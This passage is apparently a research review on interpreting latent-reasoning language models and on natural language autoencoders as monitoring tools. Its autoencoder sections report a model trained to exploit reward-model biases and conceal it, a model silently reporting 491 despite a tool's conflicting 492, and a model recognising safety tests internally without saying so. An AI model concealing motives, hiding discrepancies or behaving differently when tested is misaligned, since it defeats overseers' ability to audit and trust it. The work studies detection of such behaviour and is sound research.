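To trace how a disturbance spreads, Li and colleagues also zeroed one thought, stopped the model at each later step, and measured how much the probabilities for the correct answer had shifted. In models that write out their reasoning, the disturbance mainly affected the next step. In latent models it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early thought to the last one. Decoded thoughts such as 30, 40, 70 can therefore look like a chain when read in order, even if the model doesn't use them as one.

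Their early-stopping results need careful interpretation because the paper counts a problem as solved from the first step at which the model gives the right answer, even if its answer later changes. The reported number of solved GSM8K problems keeps rising until the sixth step, but this way of counting means it can never fall, and a few lucky guesses at each step would be enough to raise it.

### Finding and verifying a whole solution

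If the thoughts contain a solution, we should be able to recover all of it, not just a few of its numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this on GSM8K, the one benchmark where their models needed the thoughts. They took the ten most probable tokens at each latent step and searched them for the numbers in a known correct solution, working backwards from the answer. For Carmen's puzzles, the search starts from 70, looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then looks for the numbers used to calculate them.

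For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the complete standard solution in the latent thoughts for 54% of the problems the model got right. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. For the other three models, the final figure was 65 to 71%, but only 8 to 17% without numbers from the question, because their thoughts mostly held results and not the numbers used to compute them. A control search for solutions to five unrelated problems with the same number of steps found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time, so ten tokens per position aren't enough to spell out just any solution.

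When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in only 24 to 36% of cases, compared with 65 to 93% when they answered correctly. This difference suggests that the models use these solutions, but the method exaggerates it because the search can begin only if the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. That is always true when the model is right, but it was true in only 46.5 to 56% of the wrong cases. Among those, the search must have found a complete solution between 43% and 77% of the time. So a model often has a correct solution in its thoughts and still gives the wrong answer. In these cases, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the thoughts encoded an incorrect solution more strongly.

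They then tried to recover solutions without knowing them in advance. Their method has three stages:

1. Take the most probable whole number at each latent step as a result, and list every sum, difference, product or quotient that could have produced it from the available numbers.
2. Test each candidate by changing one of its numbers in the question. If the step really is 10 × 3 = 30, then changing the time per crossword to 12 minutes should change the decoded number to 36. Each candidate gets three such tests.
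3. Start from the final answer and link the verified steps backwards into a complete solution.

The experiment used 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each fit into one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower.

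An overseer might use a missing solution as a warning that the answer is wrong. But in some cases the solution is missing because of a simple arithmetic error. If a model adds 30 and 40 and gets 80, no correct equation leads from those two numbers to its answer, so the method can't complete the solution even if the model went through every step.

The second-stage tests are also weaker than they sound, because they change the question rather than the latent thought. They show that the decoded 30 depends on the crossword numbers in the right way, which rules out coincidence, but they don't show that the final answer depends on the 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the recovered solutions as plausible hypotheses, not as causes.

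### The breadth-first-search claim

Hao and colleagues claimed that Coconut searches several routes at once on ProsQA. Aswal and colleagues repeated the measurement behind this claim on the whole test set, using up to four thoughts. Beyond four thoughts, only 26 problems still had more than one candidate to choose from. Like Hao and colleagues, they found that Coconut gave more probability to the correct category as it took more thoughts, and that its probabilities became more concentrated.

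The pause-token model did the same on GPT-2, arguably more clearly than Coconut on Llama. Mixing up the curriculum stages while leaving the feedback in place reversed the pattern on GPT-2: the model started out confident and got worse with depth. The pattern therefore depends on the curriculum, not the feedback. This makes sense because, at the stage with two thoughts, the model would learn that the text after them continues from a category two steps from the start, whether the two positions held hidden states or pause tokens.

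The search pattern doesn't appear in untrained models, although Aswal and colleagues also state more broadly that patterns attributed to latent reasoning do. Plain GPT-2 gave almost no probability to the candidates, and a model trained only to write out its steps did worse with depth. Plain GPT-2 did attend heavily to the thought positions when the researchers inserted them artificially. That is a good reason to distrust attention as evidence that a model uses its thoughts, but it has little to do with search.

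Other results support the same conclusion. On ProsQA, Coconut's successive thoughts on GPT-2 were so similar that copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any model Aswal and colleagues fitted. A search that reaches new categories at every step should change the vector more than that. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had already found that the answer rarely depends on the thoughts.

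Li and colleagues looked for a different kind of superposition on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. They picked questions that a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, and after each thought they measured the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, which is high when neither answer dominates. This number was low from the start when they scored the answers in the model's usual answer format, but it stayed much higher and dropped only at the last step when they used a separate prompt designed for probing. Whether a thought seems to hold two answers therefore depends on the method used to read it. Even the higher reading would not show that the model was following two lines of reasoning.

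This leaves very little support for the claim that fine-tuned Coconut models use their continuous thoughts to search on ProsQA. They may still search in some other way, for example while reading the prompt, since GPT-2 has 12 layers and ProsQA needs at most six steps. Zhu and colleagues' proof that continuous thoughts can carry out such a search still holds. So do their attention measurements in a two-layer model trained from scratch, which has far fewer layers for finding the route in a single pass. A convincing demonstration would need a problem that the model can't solve without its thoughts, and a patching experiment showing that later steps use the alternatives stored in earlier ones.

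### Edits that improve accuracy

In contrast to these mostly sceptical results, Chang and colleagues argue that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps, and that the early ones are "causal hubs" that steer the answer. Their main evidence is that editing the thoughts improved results in models with up to 8 billion parameters, without retraining.

They tried five edits. The first moves the thoughts towards a linear map's prediction of the hidden states the model would have had at the end of a written step. The next two edit the second thought. One rotates it towards a vector from a retrieved example, and the other moves it a small distance in a direction that makes the correct answer more likely. The fourth pulls hidden states closer to the model's token vectors, and the fifth moves them in a direction that lowers the value of a function trained to decrease as reasoning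 progresses.

Across three base models, two training methods and four benchmarks, every edit raised accuracy, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The largest gain was for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, which went from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K, or about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319. The results have no error bars, and all five edits in each setting share one baseline, so a baseline that was low by chance would make all five look good. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce gains in all 24 settings.

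It's less clear what we can conclude about reasoning from the gains, because a small push towards the right answer can help even if the vector never held a reasoning step. For the edit that follows the correct answer's direction, the source of that direction also matters a great deal, since the correct answer isn't available when the model is in use.

Chang and colleagues' interventions support more modest conclusions than the ones they draw. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Keeping just the first thought lowered this to 8.7%, a smaller reduction than one would expect if that thought were a causal hub, though the hub they edit is the second thought. Targeted edits had larger effects, changing 21.5% and 24.1% of answers. Transplanting a whole sequence of thoughts from another problem changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning.

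They still considered the transplant a success, because 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% of the written ones. But if a transplant had no real effect, tiny random shifts would go in that direction about half the time. The written transplants changed nearly every answer, so they clearly had an effect, even though the new answer often matched neither problem's.

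Aswal and colleagues included a comparison with random directions, which the table of results above lacks. They calculated the directions in which a small change to a thought most affects the model's error, then edited thoughts along those directions or along the same number of random ones. On GSM8K, removing the sensitive directions reduced accuracy in every model, while removing random ones had no effect. This is good evidence that the models use a small part of each thought. However, amplifying the sensitive directions changed about as many answers as amplifying random ones, so a large enough change in any direction disrupts the model.

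On ProsQA, by contrast, removing the sensitive directions made no difference, but strongly amplifying them in Coconut changed many more answers than amplifying random ones did. A thought can therefore influence an answer when it is amplified enough, even though the model doesn't need it. This would explain how Chang and colleagues could steer answers with thoughts that made little difference when removed or transplanted.

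### Task, training method and model

The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions. The results differ most between tasks. Latent thoughts hardly matter on ProsQA or ProntoQA, matter somewhat on CommonsenseQA, and matter most on arithmetic, where a model has to calculate new values and keep them for later.

Within arithmetic, the results also depend on the training method and the base model, and two different kinds of test show the same pattern. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B, the share of problems with a verified solution fell by as much as 49 points. For CODI, it changed by at most 8 points. In patching experiments by Aswal and colleagues, the contents of the thoughts likewise mattered for CODI on both base models, but for Coconut only on GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues' finding that swapping thoughts had little effect in an 8B Coconut model fits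 this pattern, as does the original Coconut experiment on Llama 3-8B, where the method barely beat direct answers.

Li and colleagues found that Coconut is more sensitive than CODI to having its thoughts overwritten, which seems to contradict this. But they overwrote the thoughts with zeros, which tests how well a model handles a vector it never encountered in training. A model may fail that test even if its answers don't depend on what its thoughts contain. Repeating the experiment with thoughts from other problems would show whether Coconut's answers depend more on the contents of its thoughts than CODI's do.

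The comparison between tasks may also be flawed, because Aswal and colleagues trained a separate model for each benchmark, as did Dilgren and Wiegreffe in their early-stopping tests. A model trained only on ProsQA can learn to ignore its latent thoughts. A model also trained on arithmetic might learn to use them, and might then use them on ProsQA as well.

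## Trained translators from activations to language

Lenses produce only single tokens, so they would miss most of a reasoning step that takes a whole sentence to express. Researchers can instead train a language model to take in a hidden state and describe it in sentences. No published study appears to have applied this method to Coconut, CODI, Huginn or Ouro, so the results below come from ordinary transformers unless otherwise noted.

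### Questions about an activation

The first trained translators answered questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data that Pan and colleagues built for them. Each example pairs a hidden state from a conversation with a question whose answer is clear from an instruction in that conversation. If a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, the question might be how the assistant engages the user. The translator receives only the question and the hidden state.

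Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They found that oracles answer better after learning to reconstruct text from hidden states. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), oracles can also recover secrets that a model learned in fine-tuning and that are not in its input.

However, an oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to prevent such guesses by using two models. One turns the hidden state back into text without seeing any question, and the other answers from that text alone.

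Oracles also need training examples in which researchers already know what the hidden state contains. For latent reasoning, they mostly don't.

### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in May 2026, don't need known answers. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

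- The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which a hidden state h replaces one token's vector. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor reads z and tries to rebuild h. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned linear map and shift that turn its last hidden state into an estimate of h.

Training minimises the average squared error

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

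where R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

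These formulas don't require z to be readable, or even related to what h represents. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore train both models on summaries first. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to track to predict the next token. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from the hidden state at the end of each snippet. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6 to 0.8, with a penalty to stop the verbaliser from drifting too far.

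In one case study, researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that value. Attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another, supported this account.

Researchers can also edit a description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's hidden state. In one example, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the hidden state. The model then tended to rhyme with "mouse"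 or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time.

### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help investigate a model that conceals its behavior. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

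In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the target model's odd behaviour. It succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The auditor could not search the target's training data in either case.

This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The NLA also had an advantage, since its two models started as copies of the target and so had the fictional study in their weights. An auditor of a real model could also start from copies, but this leaves open whether the descriptions came from the hidden state or from the verbaliser's own weights. The results also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later one mentioned individual biases but not the idea of exploiting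 a reward model. An NLA also helped an auditor that could search all of the target's training data, but not one that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, where a search often turned up the fictional study almost immediately.

### Test awareness in activations and in text

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. To measure this recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to describe Opus 4.6's hidden states at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as test-aware if any description mentioned a test or benchmark, and separately checked whether the model wrote that it was being tested.

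On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions of its activations indicated that it knew it was being tested in 16% of cases, but its text never did. The descriptions indicated this awareness in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text.

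These percentages are hard to interpret because one description in 50 is enough to flag a response. If 0.3% of descriptions were false alarms, the rule would flag about 14% of responses. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the false-alarm rate is lower than that, though false alarms may be more common on text that looks like an exam. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how test-like a situation seemed. The descriptions showed more awareness of being tested when the researchers pushed the model's hidden states towards a representation of being tested, and less when they pushed the other way. Awareness also tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic.

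The NLA also missed some cases. In a scenario that tempts Opus 4.6 to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected test awareness less often than the model wrote about being tested. Its descriptions didn't mention testing even right next to the passages where the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in a test.

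### Good reconstruction, misleading description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the reconstruction score compares vectors, not claims, so a false description can still score well. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The false name still helps the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives the accuracy of claims in NLA descriptions as about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. The rate of false claims stayed about the same as the FVE rose during training.

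These checks compare claims about the input with the text, so researchers can't use them to check claims about the model's reasoning.

A description can also be true but uninformative, because most of a good score can come from quoting the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads hidden states from 12 consecutive positions and describes the last one. On average, its descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with 0.8 for the full system.

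The two language models can also do some of the reasoning themselves. If a hidden state encodes "10 minutes per crossword, 3 crosswords", the verbaliser could multiply the numbers and write "30" even if the original model never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could in principle make such inferences. They found little sign of a private code between the two models, since the FVE dropped only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French.

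### Which internal states can be put into words

Translators are useful for monitoring reasoning only if the states that matter can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such states in Claude models with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer l, it averages how a small change in a hidden state would affect the final-layer states at the same and later positions:

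J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ], for t′ ≥ t

The average covers positions in a thousand prompts. The lens decodes a hidden state h as softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)), where W_U is the output decoder's matrix. If J_l left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The result lists words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

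Only a small part of a hidden state takes this form. Gurnee and colleagues call it the J-space and define it as the part that a combination of a few word directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce. It never accounts for more than 10% of the hidden state's variance. To measure its influence, they represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, split that representation into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped each part separately. Swapping the J-space part, which held 10 to 15% of the representation's variance, redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest redirected it in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the rest from acting through the J-space.

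Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that models without their J-space contents still write fluently and recall facts, but their multi-step reasoning drops to almost nothing. This is encouraging for monitoring because it suggests that ordinary models do much of their flexible reasoning in a form close to words. But the intermediate steps in the swap experiments all had short names, such as "spider" or "China", so the experiments provide no evidence about steps without short names. Swaps between number words also worked poorly. Either the models handle small numbers outside the J-space, or they represent them differently from the number tokens. Either possibility matters for latent reasoning because most of the evidence from continuous thoughts concerns arithmetic.

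The J-space result also exposes a weakness in the NLA score. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the J-space makes up at most 10% of a hidden state. The two percentages come from slightly different calculations, but a description could apparently score well while missing most of what drives the reasoning.

### The Jacobian lens on Ouro and Huginn

The closest test on latent reasoners uses the Jacobian lens rather than a trained translator. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the lens to the larger Ouro model, which has four loops, and to Huginn, which has 16. They treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer.

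When Ouro was asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop, then "Italy" from the second loop on. When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third loop and stayed readable until the last.

The results depended heavily on which state the lens was fitted to. In Ouro, a lens fitted to the model's final state, as is usual, showed only punctuation in the first three loops. Lenses fitted to the end of each loop found the concepts that the first lens missed. In Huginn, each lens worked only for the one or two loops before the point it was fitted to. But lenses for different loops were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991), so researchers could fit one and reuse it.

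Interventions were harder than in an ordinary model. Swapping one concept for another only in Ouro's second loop produced the predicted answer in just 21% of trials, because later loops often recomputed the original concept from the prompt. Making the swap in all three remaining loops raised this to 38%, close to the 42% for an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model. For Huginn, swaps on two-step factual questions succeeded in only 5 of 90 trials. Huginn answered just 28% of those questions correctly without a swap, so there was often no chain of reasoning to redirect.

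These results suggest that looping doesn't by itself make a model's concepts unreadable. They are more positive than those of Lu and colleagues, who found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in Huginn's arithmetic, though the two studies used different tasks. The lens still misses information that a model stores for later but that doesn't currently affect what it writes.

### What translators for latent reasoners would need

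Nobody seems to have trained a translator for these models, so what follows is inference. For looped models, ordinary text would supply plenty of training data, because every token passes through the loops. Researchers would have to train the translator on several loops or show that one trained on a single loop works on the others. Such transfer is plausible for Huginn, because its lenses are nearly identical, but Ouro rebuilds its concepts in each loop and may need more varied data.

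Continuous thoughts don't occur in ordinary text, so researchers would have to collect them by running the model on suitable problems. Existing models have mostly been trained on narrow benchmarks, so a translator might learn to describe the type of problem instead of the individual reasoning step. Researchers would also have to choose which vector to translate. Aswal and colleagues write the vector fed back after step t as g(hₜ), where hₜ is the hidden state and g either leaves it unchanged or is a learned function. For CODI, which uses a small network for g, the translator should read that network's output, since the next step receives it.

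The initial training on summaries is also a problem, because a continuous thought has no new text to summarise. Training on summaries of the question would teach the verbaliser to repeat the question. The written step that the thought replaced would be a more natural target, but Hao and colleagues stress that Coconut isn't trained to encode that step in the thought.

Reusing an existing translator might avoid this. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that NLAs lose little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model, but training a model to reason in vectors may change it far more than light fine-tuning does. Small models pose another practical problem, because a standard NLA for a GPT-2 Coconut model would use GPT-2 to write the descriptions. A larger model would write better descriptions, but it could also do more of the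 reasoning itself.

Researchers could first test a verbaliser on problems with known intermediate values. In the templates that Cywinski and colleagues used, a description of CODI's third thought should mention 8 when a team of 3 recruits 5 members. The verbaliser might calculate the 8 from the question itself, so researchers could overwrite the thought with one containing a different value and see whether the description gives the new value or the one implied by the question. They could also edit the 8 in the description, convert the change back into a vector, and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted. In Ouro, they would probably have to apply such an edit in every remaining loop.

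Liang and Pan's long modular-arithmetic problems would make a good negative test. Their model seems to skip the early steps, so a translator that listed every step would probably be inventing the early ones. Current NLAs get specific details right only 24% of the time on ordinary text, so they would probably do badly on tests that depend on exact numbers.

The number of tokens needed for descriptions limits how much a translator could cover. Describing six continuous thoughts would take about 3,000 tokens, which is manageable. Describing each loop for a single Huginn token with 32 loops would take about 16,000.

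A translator would also need to keep working as training continues. If reinforcement learning moved a model's latent steps away from language, retraining the NLA could restore its FVE without restoring the meaning of its descriptions, as the early garbled runs showed. Researchers would need to repeat the tests with known values after each stage of training, unless they trained the decoder together with the reasoner from the start. Wang and Reid found that their main results for Ouro hardly changed after further training on about 8.3 million supervised reasoning examples. This is some evidence of stability, but supervised training gives a model much less freedom to develop its own representations than reinforcement learning on final answers does.

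## Which methods for analysing written reasoning carry over

Researchers test written reasoning by reading it, cutting it short, inserting mistakes, rewording it, planting hints in the question, and having the model regenerate a step. Each test relies on some feature of the reasoning, such as words a person can read or a choice the model could have made differently, and the test carries over if latent reasoning has the same feature.

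Looped models such as Ouro still write text, so all these tests work on it, but the results may cover less of the reasoning. If deleting a line from Ouro's solution leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have worked out the deleted content again between two tokens. Any transformer might do this, but the larger Ouro model has 192 layer computations per token in which to do it. Continuous thoughts and the steps inside loops contain no words, so a person or a monitor model can read them only through a lens or translator, which may miss content or add content that was not there.

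### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation needs a point where the reasoning can stop and the answer can begin. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) interrupted a model after each sentence of its reasoning, prompted it for a final answer 100 times, and compared those answers with the ones it gave when interrupted one sentence earlier.

For a continuous-thought model, truncation means running fewer latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* and found that answers to logic problems rarely changed. When answers do change, it may be because the model wasn't trained to answer after so few steps. CODI always trains with six latent steps, so it has had no practice at answering after two. Coconut has trained with fewer latent steps, but it then wrote out the remaining reasoning in text before answering.

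For a looped model, truncating the reasoning means stopping after fewer loops. One way to test this is to let the model run all its loops and decode what it would have written after each. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models. In six of them, including four versions of Ouro, 76 to 89% of answer tokens had reached their final value after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% had, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%.

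The other test, generating the whole answer with fewer loops, shows a large benefit from Ouro's later loops, which look almost unnecessary in the figures above. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the larger reasoning version of Ouro solved almost no AIME 2025 problems with one loop and about half with four.

The two results are compatible. Olszowiec and colleagues decoded the first loop's choices along an answer that the full model had already written, so every choice started from good text. Many tokens in a solution are also easy to predict. If one token in ten differs, a 1,000-token solution contains 100 changes, and later steps build on them. To test whether the loops matter for an answer, an analyst has to regenerate the answer with fewer loops, which Olszowiec and colleagues left to future work.

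### Inserting errors

Inserting an error into a reasoning trace is more informative than removing part of the trace, because the experimenter can predict which wrong answer should follow. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing the end of a written trace generally did less damage than inserting a plausible but wrong final value, which models often copied.

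The same test on a continuous thought needs a vector that encodes the wrong value. Cywinski and colleagues had such vectors for CODI because they knew which thought held which number. Without that knowledge, researchers have to overwrite the thought with something arbitrary, and the choice can determine the result. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) replaced all the thoughts in a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B and trained on ProsQA. Average vectors changed 0.39% of the answers, random noise of the same magnitude changed 1.40%, and zeros changed 36.91%. Only the result with zeros suggests that the thoughts are important, but the lower figures are probably a better guide because zeros are so unlike the vectors the model normally processes.

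The effect of noise also depends on the form of the question. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of GSM8K, one requiring a numerical answer and the other a choice between two options. As training went on, noise changed more answers on the numerical version but fewer on the two-option version.

Huginn can undo an inserted error because it receives the encoded question again in every loop. When Wang and Reid cut off the question from loop 8 on, the correct answer's median rank among the decoded tokens worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they switched to the encoding of a question that differed by one word, Huginn answered the new question in all 30 configurations, even when the switch came as late as loop 12 of 16. The state seems to retain content for only about two loops without the question. A wrong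 value inserted early would therefore probably fade as Huginn worked out the right one again, and this fading would not show that the value was unimportant.

Ouro receives the question only once and is much more fragile. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state at the last token of the prompt, before the first loop. When the noise was twice as large as the state, the smaller Ouro model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 73% to 25%. Of the 73 answers that changed, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 started reasoning without reaching an answer. The lower refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the noise switched off the model's safety training. With noise four times as large as the state, Ouro wrote broken or unrelated text.

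Huginn and two other models that receive the question again as they reason refused at their usual rates even when the noise was 50 times as large as the starting state. So adding random noise to Ouro is more like garbling the question than changing a reasoning step.

### Rewording a step

Paraphrasing tests whether a model relies on what a written step means or on some pattern in its wording. The experimenter has to know which changes preserve the meaning, and nobody can judge this for a vector the way a speaker of the language can for a sentence. A small rotation of a continuous thought might leave its meaning unchanged, or it might turn an 8 into a 9.

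The nearest substitute for paraphrasing is to replace a latent thought with another that decodes to the same value. Cywinski and colleagues did this using averages of thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values, and accuracy stayed the same. However, this swap controls only for content that the experimenter can already decode, while paraphrasing is meant to catch content that a reader would miss. Researchers could try the same swap inside a loop, but it would have the same limitation.

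### Planting hints

In a hint test, the experimenter checks whether a hint in the question changes the answer, and then whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The first check works on any model because it only requires changing the question.

Jin and colleagues used a related test on ProsQA. They changed one link in each graph so that the correct answer switched from A to B, and confirmed the switch with a search algorithm. They then measured counterfactual responsiveness:

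CFR = P(the model answers B after the edit | it answered A before the edit)

A GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps scored 0.725, compared with 0.166 for Coconut and 0.038 for CODI, although Coconut was the most accurate on the original questions. Late in training, Coconut got 96.8% of questions right after edits that left the answer unchanged, so the edits themselves weren't enough to make it fail. After edits that changed the answer, it got only 20.9% right and mostly kept giving the old answer.

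Between epochs 11 and 20 of training, as vectors replaced more of the written steps, Coconut's CFR fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% over the same period, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the drop. A high CFR wouldn't prove that a model followed the right path, since a model using a shortcut might also respond to the edit, but a low CFR is good evidence that it didn't.

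The second part of a hint test would involve looking for the hint in the decoded thoughts. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Zhang and colleagues showed that Coconut picks up misleading cues, but not whether the cues can be decoded from its thoughts. A missing hint would also be hard to interpret, because the decoder may have failed to detect it or the model may have used it while reading the question. A written explanation that leaves out the hint is misleading because it gives other reasons for the answer, whereas a vector contains no stated reasons.

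Both parts work on a looped model's written reasoning. The extra layers could let the model act on more hints without mentioning them, but this is a guess.

### Resampling a step

Truncation underestimates the importance of early steps. A plan in the first line may determine the whole solution, but a model that has to answer right after it will often be wrong because it hasn't done the calculations yet. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also let the model finish reasoning before it answers.

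One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model writes, "I should check the first digit." The importance of this sentence can be measured in four steps:

1. Run the model 100 times from just after the sentence and record the final answers.
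2. Run it 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it writes a new sentence there each time.
3. Keep only the runs from step 2 in which the new sentence means something different. Bogdan and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, and require the similarity to be below the median for their data.
4. Compare the two sets of answers using the KL divergence:

importance = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

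Here S is the original sentence, T is the new one, A is the answer in runs with S, and A′ is the answer in runs without it. Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of runs with the sentence and 50% of runs without it, and otherwise answers 20. The importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The importance would be 0 if the sentence made no difference.

In 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, sentences containing plans or doubts were more important by this measure than calculations. When the model had to answer immediately, calculations ranked highest. Earlier sentences may already have determined which calculations the model would do.

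Suppose a Coconut model solves the problem with six continuous thoughts, and we want to know how important the third one is. Step 1 works, but step 2 doesn't, because the model computes its thoughts without sampling. The same question and first two thoughts always produce the same third thought, even over a hundred reruns, so the two sets of answers have the same distribution. The measured importance would be zero for every thought, even one that determined the answer.

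The analyst therefore has to create the alternatives, for instance by adding noise. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) varies continuous thoughts with Gaussian noise or with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's weights, and warns that arbitrary noise can easily distort the reasoning. *GTS* (2026) trains a sampler to choose noise that suits the context. On Coconut and CODI, the chance of getting at least one correct answer generally rose with the number of samples, but with only two samples, both Gaussian noise and the trained sampler could do slightly worse than no noise.

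These methods aim to improve accuracy, not to measure the importance of a step. Measuring importance requires noise strong enough to change what the thought represents, but weak enough to leave a vector the model might have produced. It isn't clear that any amount of noise meets both conditions.

Another option is to copy the third thought from a different problem. The copied vector is one the model actually produced, but it doesn't belong in its new context, such as a thought about crosswords in a question about binary digits. The model may never have encountered such a combination, so if the answer changes, the cause could be either the thought's content or the mismatch.

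Step 3 is also a problem because no embedding model can compare the meanings of two latent thoughts. In arithmetic, an analyst could keep only replacements that decode to a different number, if the decoder is reliable.

Even if adding noise or patching worked as a substitute for resampling, the results would mean something different. Resampling a sentence shows what the model tends to do when it doesn't write that sentence. A deterministic model always produces the same latent steps from the same input, so noise and patching show only what happens when those steps are changed from outside. Models that sample their latent steps at random, as some versions of soft thinking do, would avoid this problem.

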